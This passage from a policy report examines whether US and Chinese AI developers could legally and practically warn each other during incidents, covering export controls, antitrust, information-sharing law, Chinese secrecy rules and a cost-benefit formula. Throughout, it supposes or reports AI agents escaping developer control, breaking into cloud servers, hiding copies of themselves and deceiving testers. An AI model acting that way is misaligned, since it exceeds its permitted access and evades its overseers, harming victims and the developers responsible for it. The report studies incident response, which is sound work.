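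The export regulations limit what a warning can contain, but they don't ban warnings. If OpenAI told Alibaba that a runaway agent was using a particular account on Alibaba's cloud, OpenAI would not be exporting technology, because nobody could build or operate anything with that fact. The same is true of the address of a server that holds stolen weights. Instructions for running the stolen model probably are technology, and whether they need a license depends on how BIS classifies the model and on who receives them.

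BIS controls the technology for developing intrusion software (programs that get past a computer's defenses). But it exempts information that companies exchange to fix a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident, as long as the recipient is responsible for the fix or the response. OpenAI could rely on this exemption to tell Alibaba how an agent had got into Alibaba's servers. It would have a weaker case for explaining how the agent had got out of OpenAI's own test, since Alibaba is not responsible for fixing that.

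The exemption doesn't help if the recipient is on the Entity List, a register of foreign companies and institutions that need special permission to receive American goods, software or technology. When the Commerce Department listed the Singapore company Megaspeed and six others in November 2026, it required a license for everything subject to the regulations and said it would deny applications by default, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). Z.ai is the clearest problem case among the leading Chinese model developers. The department listed it in January 2025 under its old name, Zhipu.

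Even so, a listing restricts exports, not conversation, so an American company may phone Z.ai to say that a server needs to come offline. Z.ai may also send Anthropic a detailed warning without an American license, because the list doesn't restrict what American companies receive. The difficulty comes when Z.ai asks how to stop a Claude agent and Anthropic wants to answer.

One of the companies listed in November, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Its listing does not extend to the parent company in Hangzhou. But if Alibaba's backup duty officer worked for Apex, an American company might need a license to send her technical details that it could freely send to her colleague in Hangzhou. The companies should therefore record each contact's legal employer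 in their directory.

DeepSeek could be added to the list at short notice. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel had approved its addition, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The panel approved it in 2025, according to *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (Global Times, 2026). If relations worsened, DeepSeek might lose access to technical details just when Washington and Beijing most needed to avoid misunderstandings. Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba's parent company do not appear to be on the list.

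Alibaba is, however, on a different American list. *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions* (Frontado, 2026) reported in June that the Trump administration had designated it a Chinese military company. That designation mainly restricts Pentagon purchases and doesn't require a license to send Alibaba information. But a willful export violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, so a lawyer who saw Alibaba on any American blacklist would probably want to check before approving a message.

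In November 2026, BIS (2026) also issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers, aimed at arrangements that use data centers in third countries to get around export limits. Sending a warning doesn't give anyone access to a chip, but if two companies investigated an incident together, exchanging log files would be safer than letting each other's engineers log in to a data center.

### Antitrust law and the September lawsuit

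The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade, including trade with foreign countries. Courts usually treat agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or limit output as illegal regardless of their purpose. They judge most other agreements by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition, a test called the rule of reason.

A warning about an accident should pass that test easily. Felstead (2025) thinks that sharing incident reports is unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns, and that courts would probably uphold most safety cooperation (*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). He considers uncertainty the main deterrent, since a company may decide that even an investigation that clears it would cost too much.

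The legal risk depends heavily on what one company asks the other to do. Felstead examines a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers tell each other when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, and then all pause similar work. If Alibaba heard about an accident at OpenAI and independently decided to postpone a model, there would be no agreement and little risk. But Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would treat a signed contract between the two to pause as an agreement to limit output. An emergency message should therefore ask the other company to act on accounts, servers and stolen copies, and never to delay a product.

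On September 18, 2026, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California over an alleged agreement of that kind. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs trace most of the coordination to September 12. That day Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several developers described the competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* summarizes the claim as a public agreement to restrain competition.

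The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country and argue that slower progress would give those customers less for their money. They don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their theory doesn't obviously cover security warnings, since a ChatGPT subscription wouldn't lose value if OpenAI told Alibaba about an intruder.

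The suit may still make lawyers nervous about emergency contacts. The plaintiffs inferred an agreement largely from public statements that executives made on one day, and they could more easily portray private calls between competitors as secret coordination. A complete written record of each call would be the best defense.

Amodei anticipated the antitrust problem in his essay, writing that it would help if the US government mediated "or at least enable[d]" talks between developers, and asking for a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman thought safety work did not need to wait for one. In November 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce published *AI & Antitrust*, in which most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

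The experts' preference seems right for emergency warnings, because antitrust law already allows them and companies need reassurance more than an exception. A waiver for American developers' talks about slowing down also might not cover a call to Alibaba. China's Anti-Monopoly Law also prohibits some agreements between competitors, including agreements to restrict the development of new technology, so limiting what a message may request would help in both countries.

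### The cyber information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields American companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or each other, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The law is due to expire on December 11, 2026.

The protection also covers foreign recipients, because the U.S. Code (2023) defines a private entity broadly enough to include a foreign company. The definition excludes a "foreign power," a term that covers foreign governments and entities they direct and control. Alibaba is a private company with shareholders in many countries, so it should qualify. An opponent could argue that its Communist Party committee or its obedience to regulators shows state control, but neither proves that the government runs the company. A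 Chinese state-owned company would have a much harder time qualifying.

The law protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators," which include an attacker's methods, the flaws the attacker exploits and a description of stolen information. The size and hash of a stolen model file should count, as should the address and account that a runaway agent is using to break into a network. The law would probably not cover a warning about a model that had deceived its testers but never touched an outside system.

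Under the U.S. Code, companies may share these indicators for cybersecurity purposes "notwithstanding any other provision of law," as long as they protect classified information. Read literally, this clause would override even the Entity List. No court appears to have decided whether it does, so a company that relied on it to send technical details to Z.ai would risk prosecution.

Another section of the U.S. Code bars lawsuits over sharing or receiving an indicator under the law. It would protect Anthropic if an Alibaba customer sued it for passing on the address of the customer's server, but it would not protect OpenAI from a lawsuit over letting an agent escape.

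Congress let these protections lapse in the fall of 2025 and has since renewed them only for short periods. One extension ran to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 business groups asked in November for a 10-year renewal in the annual defense bill. The House version of the bill included one, but the Senate version didn't. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the relevant committee, has refused to allow a long renewal unless Congress also restricts government pressure on social media companies.

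A lapse of CISA 2015 would not make warnings illegal, but it would remove the safe harbor from civil liability and the antitrust and privilege protections, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* Michael Daniel, who leads a group of companies that share information about cyber threats, told Roll Call that he had not seen much change in sharing, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting. A contact between American and Chinese developers would also be new, and the companies would have more reasons to hesitate than most.

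Separate privacy rules apply to customers' data. The 2015 law requires a company to remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. The older Stored Communications Act generally forbids providers of communication services to disclose the contents of customers' messages, but lets them give account records to anyone except American government bodies. It is unclear how far the act applies to conversations with a chatbot. If Anthropic warned DeepSeek about a criminal using both companies' models, sending account identifiers and times would be safer than sending the criminal's prompts.

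### Warnings as evidence

In an American court, the opposing side can generally use a company's own statements against it. If OpenAI wrote to Alibaba that an OpenAI agent had broken into a customer's server, the customer could use the message to help prove who caused the damage. The companies could agree that a warning is not an admission of fault, but a plaintiff could still use the facts in it.

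American courts usually exclude evidence of later safety improvements when a plaintiff offers it to prove negligence, so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs. This rule might not cover a warning, because a warning describes an accident and does not necessarily repair anything. OpenAI could leave its own mistakes out of the first message, but it should still say that the agent was its own, so that nobody takes the intrusion for a state attack.

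In the United States, companies that sell shares to the public must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Warning another company would not itself create a duty to tell investors, but it would make delay harder to explain. If Google warned Alibaba on a Monday about stolen Gemini weights but told investors nothing for three weeks, shareholders who lost money could cite the warning as evidence that Google had understood the problem on Monday.

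These rules don't ban warnings or limit what they can contain. They mainly make lawyers careful about wording, which is another reason to agree on the form of a warning beforehand.

### China's rules on software vulnerabilities

China's strictest limit on what a warning can contain comes from the Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products, in force since September 2021. The regulations prohibit people and organizations that find flaws from giving undisclosed details to any foreign organization or individual except the product's provider. They also prohibit supplying programs designed to exploit flaws for harmful purposes.

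An Alibaba engineer who found a way to extract customers' data from Claude could therefore tell Anthropic, because Anthropic provides Claude. She could not tell OpenAI, even if GPT had the same weakness and criminals were already exploiting it. If an agent got into both Alibaba and Amazon through an unpublished flaw in another company's software, Alibaba could tell Amazon that there was an intruder but could not explain the flaw. Amazon would have to wait for the software's maker to disclose it.

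The regulations also require a product's provider to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it, so if Google told Alibaba about a weakness in Qwen, Alibaba would have to tell the ministry. *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argued that China's Ministry of State Security gets access to such information. An American company that found a flaw shared by Qwen and its own model should therefore protect its customers before calling Alibaba.

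It is not entirely clear which weaknesses in an AI model count as vulnerabilities. The regulations cover software, which plainly includes the tools that let an agent run commands, but a phrase that gets a model to bypass its safeguards is harder to classify. China's national vulnerability database has published a warning about an alleged backdoor in Claude, so Chinese companies would be wise to assume that officials interpret "vulnerability" broadly.

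A Chinese company can be penalized after a permitted disclosure if it doesn't also promptly inform the ministry. In November 2021, an Alibaba Cloud engineer privately reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used program for recording computer activity, to the Apache Software Foundation, the American nonprofit that maintains it. The regulations allowed this because Apache was the product's provider. But the ministry learned of the flaw from another source about two weeks later. It suspended Alibaba Cloud's partnership in its system for sharing cyber threat information for six months because the company had not reported the flaw promptly. An Alibaba duty officer who remembers this case would want to notify the ministry at the same time as any foreign company.

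### China's data-export and secrecy laws

China also restricts sending personal information and "important data" abroad. Important data is data that could endanger national security, the economy or public safety if leaked or misused. Companies need a government security assessment before exporting it. Under rules the Cyberspace Administration of China issued in March 2024, a company has to apply for that assessment only if the authorities have notified it, or announced publicly, that the data is important.

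The 2024 rules also exempt most companies from the official transfer procedures if they have sent abroad the personal information of fewer than 100,000 people since January 1 of the current year, and none of it is sensitive. A warning would rarely name more than a few people, so it would normally fall well below that limit. The company would still have to follow ordinary privacy law, which often requires telling those people and getting their consent. It makes no sense to ask a suspected thief for consent, so Alibaba should leave names out of the first message if Amazon can act without them.

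An exemption for emergencies covers the protection of people's lives, health and property. It would fit a warning about an agent interfering with a hospital, but fits less well when the only victim is a company.

China's Data Security Law separately forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. The ban doesn't cover a message to Amazon's security team, but Alibaba might worry if it knew that Amazon would immediately forward the message to the FBI. CAISI, the US government's main contact for AI developers, is a better recipient than the FBI because it is not a law enforcement agency.

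The law on state secrets is the only Chinese rule likely to ban even a very short warning. It can cover defense, diplomacy, science and technology, economic matters and criminal investigations, among other areas, and government bodies decide what is secret. If someone stole a model that Alibaba was building for China's military, the theft itself might be a state secret. Providing state secrets to a foreign organization can bring a life sentence in the worst cases.

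Most commercial accidents would not qualify, but a duty officer can't be certain of that, especially after the police have opened an investigation. The revised Counter-Espionage Law of 2023 also covers other documents and data related to national security and interests. Alibaba could reduce the risk by deciding beforehand which projects are too sensitive to discuss through the emergency contact. American companies with classified contracts would have to do the same.

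China also has a list of foreign companies that may not receive certain exports. In June 2026 the commerce ministry added 10 American companies, banning the supply to them of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The companies named in Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) are mainly in defense, drones and rare earths. None is a frontier AI developer, so these additions would not stop Alibaba from sending technical details to OpenAI.

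### Two sample warnings

Suppose again that Anthropic finds a stolen copy of Claude on a server at Alibaba. It could send this message:

> A copy of a model stolen from our company has been on your server at 203.0.113.24 since about 02:30 Universal Time today. Please take the server offline and preserve its disk.

Or it could send a more detailed one:

> A copy of a model stolen from our company has been on your server at 203.0.113.24 since about 02:30 Universal Time today. The file is 1.4 terabytes, and its hash is attached. The thief got in through an unpublished flaw in another company's file-transfer program, and we attach code that reproduces the attack. We also attach the settings needed to run the model, so you can confirm it is genuine. The person offering it for download uses the name and email address below. Please take the server offline and preserve its disk.

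Alibaba could send Amazon either message about a stolen copy of a Qwen model whose weights Alibaba keeps private. The American rules in the table apply mainly to Anthropic's message, and the Chinese rules to Alibaba's.

| Rule | Bare warning | Detailed warning |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls, recipient not on the Entity List | No license needed | The settings and attack code need legal review |
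| US export controls, recipient on the Entity List | Probably no license needed | The settings and attack code need a license, which BIS would probably refuse |
| US antitrust law | Little risk | Little risk |
| US information-sharing law, while in force | Probably protected | The hash and flaw are probably protected, the settings probably not |
| US privacy law | No personal information | The name and email address need a reason to be there |
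| US civil and securities suits | Shows when the sender knew of the theft | Also shows how the thief got in |
| China's vulnerability regulations | Allowed, as it describes no flaw | Banned, unless the recipient provides the flawed program |
| China's data-export rules | Allowed | No official transfer procedure for one person, but ordinary privacy law applies |
| China's secrecy laws | Allowed, unless the theft or the model is secret | The same test, with more details to check |

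American and Chinese law allow a bare warning except in the rare case that it involves an official secret. Anthropic's lawyers might dislike admitting that somebody stole a model, but Alibaba needs to know why it should disconnect a customer's server.

The extra details cause most of the legal problems and contribute little to the takedown. Alibaba can remove a file without understanding the flaw in the file-transfer program, which weakens any claim that sharing the flaw was necessary for incident response. Running the stolen model would be an expensive and risky way to confirm what it is. The person's name would help investigators, but Alibaba already has a record of the account that rented the server.

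The file size and hash are worth keeping because they help Alibaba find copies without revealing how the thief got in or how the model works. Anthropic or Alibaba could add them to the bare warning without violating any of these bans. The company that makes the file-transfer program should get a separate message about the flaw.

A runaway agent would be a harder case. To stop it, Alibaba might need to know how it hides copies of itself or which commands shut it down. Those details could count as technology under American export rules, so although OpenAI could send the agent's account and address at once, it might have to ask a lawyer before answering follow-up questions.

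### Guidance, licenses and a form cleared in advance

Official guidance would remove doubts about messages that are already legal. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, the two federal antitrust enforcers, issued a joint policy statement on sharing cybersecurity information. They could issue a similar one on AI accidents that explicitly applies to foreign companies. BIS could confirm that a time, an address and a request to take a server offline are not controlled technology. In China, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology could explain which weaknesses in AI models count as vulnerabilities.

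Felstead also suggests replacing the general guidelines on cooperation between competitors that the American enforcers withdrew in December 2024. Under the old version, enforcers presumed some arrangements lawful, such as those whose partners together held no more than 20 percent of a market. That limit would probably exclude leading AI developers, so a new version would need a provision specifically for AI safety. Guidance wouldn't stop private lawsuits like the one in September.

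An older law lets companies that register a research or production venture limit their antitrust exposure to actual damages, instead of the triple damages that plaintiffs can otherwise win. An emergency phone number is neither research nor production, so companies would have trouble getting this protection for one.

Sending technical details to a listed company requires a license, because guidance can't authorize what a regulation bans. The Commerce Department set a useful precedent in May 2019 when, days after putting Huawei on the Entity List, it issued a temporary general license that, among other things, let companies tell Huawei about security flaws in its products. When that license ended in August 2020, the department kept a narrow exception for security research on existing networks and equipment.

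A similar standing license could allow American developers to tell any listed Chinese AI company how to stop an agent, but not to share weights, training methods or other information that would help build a competing model. A call to Z.ai would then be nearly as useful as one to Alibaba. The Huawei case also shows the limits of this remedy, because FIRST, the association of security teams, suspended Huawei while the temporary license was still in force. A license has to cover the organization that runs the directory as well as the companies in it, and its terms have to be clear enough to satisfy cautious lawyers.

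Congress could create a safe harbor, which would protect companies from lawsuits if they meet set conditions. The simplest step would be to renew the 2015 information-sharing law before it lapses again. Michael Daniel thinks the law's definitions already cover much of what AI companies need, and he would like a medium-term renewal to give lawmakers time to update it. He suggested adding attacks that use distillation. For emergency contacts, it would be more useful to add accidents in which a model escapes its developer's control without yet breaking into anything.

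The Law Reform Institute, an American group that writes legislation, has drafted an antitrust exemption for companies that exchange information or assistance to prevent, investigate or mitigate a "frontier model risk." Felstead supports the idea. The exemption could cover a warning about a deceptive model even if the model had not attacked a network. It would not change export controls or protect a developer from lawsuits over an accident.

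A form that the authorities have cleared in advance would save more time in an emergency than any other remedy. American companies could submit the form to the Justice Department for a business review, in which the department says whether it intends to challenge a planned arrangement. The department may decline to answer, and Felstead suspects that fear of a refusal is one reason AI developers have not asked. A favorable answer would cover only the department's present intentions and would not bind private plaintiffs, but it would reassure a company's lawyers.

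BIS could review the same form for controlled technology. In China, the Cyberspace Administration and the industry ministry could check it against the data and vulnerability rules and tell companies which projects to exclude. A duty officer could then fill in the approved fields without consulting a lawyer first.

The form should put technical follow-up questions on a separate page, because answering them may require a license or a ministry's permission. An American duty officer could then still send the first page to DeepSeek, even if the US government had added the company to the Entity List that day.

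## Whether a company would make the call

A developer could decide not to warn a competitor even if it had a number to call, an employee with permission to call it and a message its lawyers had approved. Giving the warning has immediate drawbacks for the developer, while the benefit is uncertain and may go mostly to other people.

### The choice as a formula

A company that considered only its own losses would call if

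$$pH + dS > C$$

- $p$ is the chance that the warning prevents harm.
- $H$ is the harm that the caller itself would suffer, such as lawsuits or retaliation against its products.
- $d$ is the chance that the event comes out even if the company stays silent.
- $S$ is the extra penalty for having kept silent.
- $C$ is the cost of telling a competitor.

Suppose an OpenAI agent is loose on Alibaba's cloud, with $p = 0.1$, $H = 200$, $d = 0.6$, $S = 40$ and $C = 50$. $H$, $S$ and $C$ are in millions of dollars, and all the figures are invented. The left side is 20 + 24 = 44, which is less than 50, so OpenAI stays silent. If legal protection cut $C$ to 30, OpenAI would call.

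| Situation | $pH$ | $dS$ | $C$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 | 24 | 50 | Silence (44 against 50) |
| Legal protection cuts $C$ to 30 | 20 | 24 | 30 | Call (44 against 30) |
| Alibaba's logs probably name an OpenAI server, so $d$ = 0.9 | 20 | 36 | 50 | Call (56 against 50) |
| The agent erased its traces, so $d$ = 0.2, with legal protection | 20 | 8 | 30 | Silence (28 against 30) |

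Managers could easily overestimate $C$. If the accident becomes public, OpenAI will lose face and customers whether or not it called. Suppose that this harm accounts for 30 of the 50 million. OpenAI already has a 60 percent chance of suffering it without calling, so calling adds only 0.4 × 30 = 12 million. With the other 20 million, the true cost is 32 million, and OpenAI should call even without legal protection.

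### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out harm to everyone else. If the agent could also do $500 million of damage to Alibaba and its customers, a 10 percent chance of preventing it would be worth $50 million to them. The call would then prevent an expected $70 million of harm in total at a cost of $50 million, some of which would only be business moving from OpenAI to its competitors. OpenAI would still stay silent if it followed the formula.

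A little conscience could be enough to make OpenAI call. In the starting case, it expects to lose only 6 million more by calling than by staying silent, so it would call if it gave other people's losses slightly more than 12 percent of the weight it gave its own. However, the engineers who feel responsible for the agent may not be the managers who decide. If managers overruled an engineer, the engineer might tell a journalist, which would raise $d$.

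A government can also override the calculation. If Washington told OpenAI not to call, $C$ would become too high for any benefit to outweigh. If the law required a warning, $S$ would rise, and in the starting case an increase from 40 to just over 50 would be enough to make the company call.

### Distillation and the cost of a call

American developers would be calling companies that they accuse of copying their models. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' outputs. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

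On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory making similar accusations against six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies said DeepSeek had distilled a dozen American models and Moonshot 18, including Anthropic's Fable 5. They said the companies spread their requests across many accounts, cloud providers and resellers to avoid detection. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes the advisory as saying this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness."

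China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. It described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry had already said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). But in September it also offered to discuss AI risks with the United States on equal terms.

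The two governments had tried to discuss distillation privately. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story, says that US Commerce Department officials raised it with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to a US official, the Chinese side said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitment. The official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms and data.

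Reuters' review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents is good evidence that distillation is widespread in China, but it does not show how much of any model's ability came from distillation. Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to train competing models.

The advisory also urged American companies, the US government and allied countries to share information about distillation. American developers can already do this under the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, though the Future of Life Institute says it is unclear how much they use it. The same security engineer at Anthropic could therefore be responsible for telling Google about Moonshot's suspected accounts and for answering an emergency call from Moonshot.

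The dispute also makes it risky for a Chinese company to call. Anthropic restricts access to Claude in China, so a Moonshot engineer who reported a dangerous flaw in Claude would probably be asked how she found it. If she found it while distilling Claude, her warning would be evidence against her employer. The rule on how recipients may use a warning should therefore bar Anthropic from using one to prove a breach of its terms. Anthropic might object that this would protect a company copying its model, but the rule could cover only the warning itself, and Anthropic could still act on evidence it found independently.

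### The political risk of being seen to help

An American company would also worry about how a call to China would look in Washington. The NSA's summary of the advisory, reprinted in Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, says that progress in Chinese models strengthens China's military and its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents and found that Chinese military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defense systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). A hostile politician could use these findings to present any contact with Alibaba as aid to the Chinese military, even if OpenAI had only asked it to turn off a server.

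The US government can also seriously damage an AI company's business. When Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. A developer might fear a similar order after admitting that it had lost control of an agent. If the product earned $5 million a day, a 10-day suspension would cost $50 million, equal to all of $C$ in the starting case. This cost would come from telling Washington rather than Alibaba, but a company making a parallel call tells both at once.

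A Chinese company has to worry about its own government, as Alibaba Cloud found in the Log4j case. The South China Morning Post's *Apache Log4j bug* reported that losing the industry ministry's support could hurt Alibaba's cloud business, though how much was hard to say. The newspaper, which Alibaba owns, also noted that telling a product's maker first is normal in the security industry.

Public support from both governments would reduce these risks without a new law. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told ABC News before the September summit that Trump and Xi only had to "create political space" by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries. It would help companies most if each government said that it wants developers to exchange emergency warnings. OpenAI could then cite that statement to a congressional committee, as Alibaba could to the ministry.

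### What companies have disclosed so far

Companies disclose criminals' misuse of their models more readily than their own accidents. OpenAI published eight reports on malicious use between February 2024 and October 2025, and Anthropic published two in 2025, according to a review by the Future of Life Institute. These reports make a developer look vigilant because someone else is the wrongdoer. The same review found no public framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

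The review listed no public incident reports from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba's cloud division. Z.ai did answer the institute's survey, saying it could restore an earlier version of a model worldwide within 12 hours, had a named incident commander, and had held at least one live emergency drill in the past year. These preparations would be useful if Z.ai received a warning, but we can infer little from them about whether it would send one.

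In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on information sharing. Anthropic got a B+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, while Z.ai and Alibaba's cloud division got a D and DeepSeek a D-. But xAI also got a D and Meta a D+, so nationality doesn't fully explain the difference. The grades are only a rough guide to how a company would behave in an emergency, because just one of the ten indicators deals directly with reporting serious incidents.

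Last summer's accidents are better evidence. By the time OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in, the victim already had the name of an OpenAI server, so $d$ was close to 1 and staying silent would have been foolish as well as wrong. Anthropic's disclosure is more encouraging, because the victims it contacted had noticed nothing. However, it came after OpenAI's announcement, when journalists and officials had begun asking every developer about escaped agents. No leading Chinese developer appears to have published a comparable account of an accident with its own agents.

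The penalty for silence can be large. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber customers and drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and told nobody else about the breach for a year. After the story came out, Uber paid American states $148 million, some of which it would have owed for the breach itself, and a jury later convicted its former security chief of obstructing federal investigators. Uber had a legal duty to tell the people affected, but OpenAI has no clear legal duty to warn Alibaba, so its penalty $S$ would probably be smaller.

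### Voluntary reporting in aviation and cybersecurity

Aviation has the best-known success in voluntary reporting. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report their own mistakes to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976. It has received more than two million reports and now gets roughly 100,000 a year. The aviation regulator, the FAA, first tried to run the program itself, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licenses. NASA removes names from the reports. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within 10 days and it involved no crime or accident.

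In the formula's terms, the FAA made $C$ very small and rewarded pilots for reporting. AI companies could copy the waiver, which resembles the promise not to use a warning as evidence of distillation. They can't copy the anonymity, because Alibaba has to know that OpenAI is calling in order to verify the message and ask questions. A pilot also reports to a neutral agency after the flight, while OpenAI would be reporting to a competitor during the accident.

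Sharing has gone less well in cybersecurity, even with the protection of the 2015 information-sharing law. The US government runs an automated system through which companies and agencies exchange signs of cyberattacks. Between 2020 and 2022 the number shared fell by more than 90 percent, according to the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, largely because a major contributor had stopped sharing. An arrangement between 12 AI companies could also collapse quickly if one or two of them, say OpenAI and Alibaba, made most of the calls.

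### Whether the recipient would believe it

The probability $p$ is roughly the chance that Alibaba believes the message, times the chance that it then acts in time, times the chance that the action works. If these are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, $p$ is 0.1, as in the starting case. If Alibaba were 90 percent likely to believe OpenAI, $p$ would rise to 0.18 and the left side of the formula to 60, so OpenAI would call even without any legal protection.

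Alibaba's engineers would have reasons to doubt a warning from an American company. A false warning could get Alibaba to disconnect a customer just before a product launch, or show a competitor how quickly its security team reacts. The distillation dispute is another reason. Edwards (2026) reports in *NSA, FBI & CISA Issue Advisory on China-Based AI Distillation Campaigns* that the agencies advised American developers to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. An engineer could reasonably suspect an American company's emergency messages if she knew that its product might be giving her employer false answers.

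Beijing's view of American motives may also affect how managers read a warning. In his September essay, Amodei said the United States should slow China's progress and keep its chip restrictions. He also said pacing AI globally would require cooperation with China. ABC News reports that China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering," and that Global Times called his remarks a Cold War playbook. If Anthropic warned Moonshot about dangerous behavior in Kimi and suggested taking the model offline, Moonshot might see the warning as an attempt to slow the company down.

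A warning is easier to believe if it embarrasses the sender and the recipient can check it. OpenAI gains little by falsely confessing to an escaped agent, and Alibaba can look up the account in its own logs within minutes. If a justified disconnection prevents four times as much harm as a mistaken one causes, Alibaba should disconnect the server whenever the warning is more than 20 percent likely to be true.

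### Whether the recipient would misuse it

Microsoft's experience is the closest real test of sending sensitive warnings to Chinese companies. Since 2008 its Active Protections Program has given security companies around the world, including Chinese ones, early details of flaws in its products so they can protect customers sooner. In July 2025 attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. Red Hot Cyber (2025) reported that the attacks compromised more than 400 organizations, including the agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile.

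The timing made investigators suspect a leak. Program members had received notices about the flaw on June 24, July 3 and July 7, and the attacks began as early as July 7. Dustin Childs of the security firm Trend Micro thought the most likely explanation was that someone in the program had used the information to build the attack, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. Nobody seems to have proved this publicly. A researcher had also demonstrated the flaws at a hacking contest in Berlin in May, so others outside Microsoft could have known about them too.

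Microsoft responded by sending less detail to members in countries, presumably including China, where companies must report flaws to their governments, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025) reports that those members now receive only general written descriptions instead of working attack code. Microsoft evidently still thought it worthwhile to warn Chinese companies after a suspected leak, as long as the warnings contained nothing an attacker could use directly. The bare warning described earlier follows the same principle.

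A recipient could also use an accident to improve its own models. The record of a Claude agent moving through Alibaba's servers would be a sample of Claude's output, which is what distillation needs. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face took about 17,600 actions, or about 0.1 percent of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February accusation. But a small sample can be useful. AsiaOne reports that in 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to build a training set for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Anthropic could not prevent this copying by staying silent, because the agent's traces would already be on Alibaba's servers.

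The recipient's government will probably see the warning too. The Atlantic Council report on China's vulnerability rules concluded that state-backed hackers later exploit the flaws that companies report, according to The Record. American companies are also close to their government. Anthropic and OpenAI took their cryptography discoveries to Washington first, so they would probably pass on a warning from Alibaba.

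This matters most for stolen weights. If Anthropic told Alibaba where to find a stolen copy of Claude, a Chinese intelligence agency could copy the file before Alibaba deleted it. A warning can therefore cause harm as well as prevent it. If $q$ is the chance that it causes harm of the same size, the formula becomes

$$(p - q)H + dS > C$$

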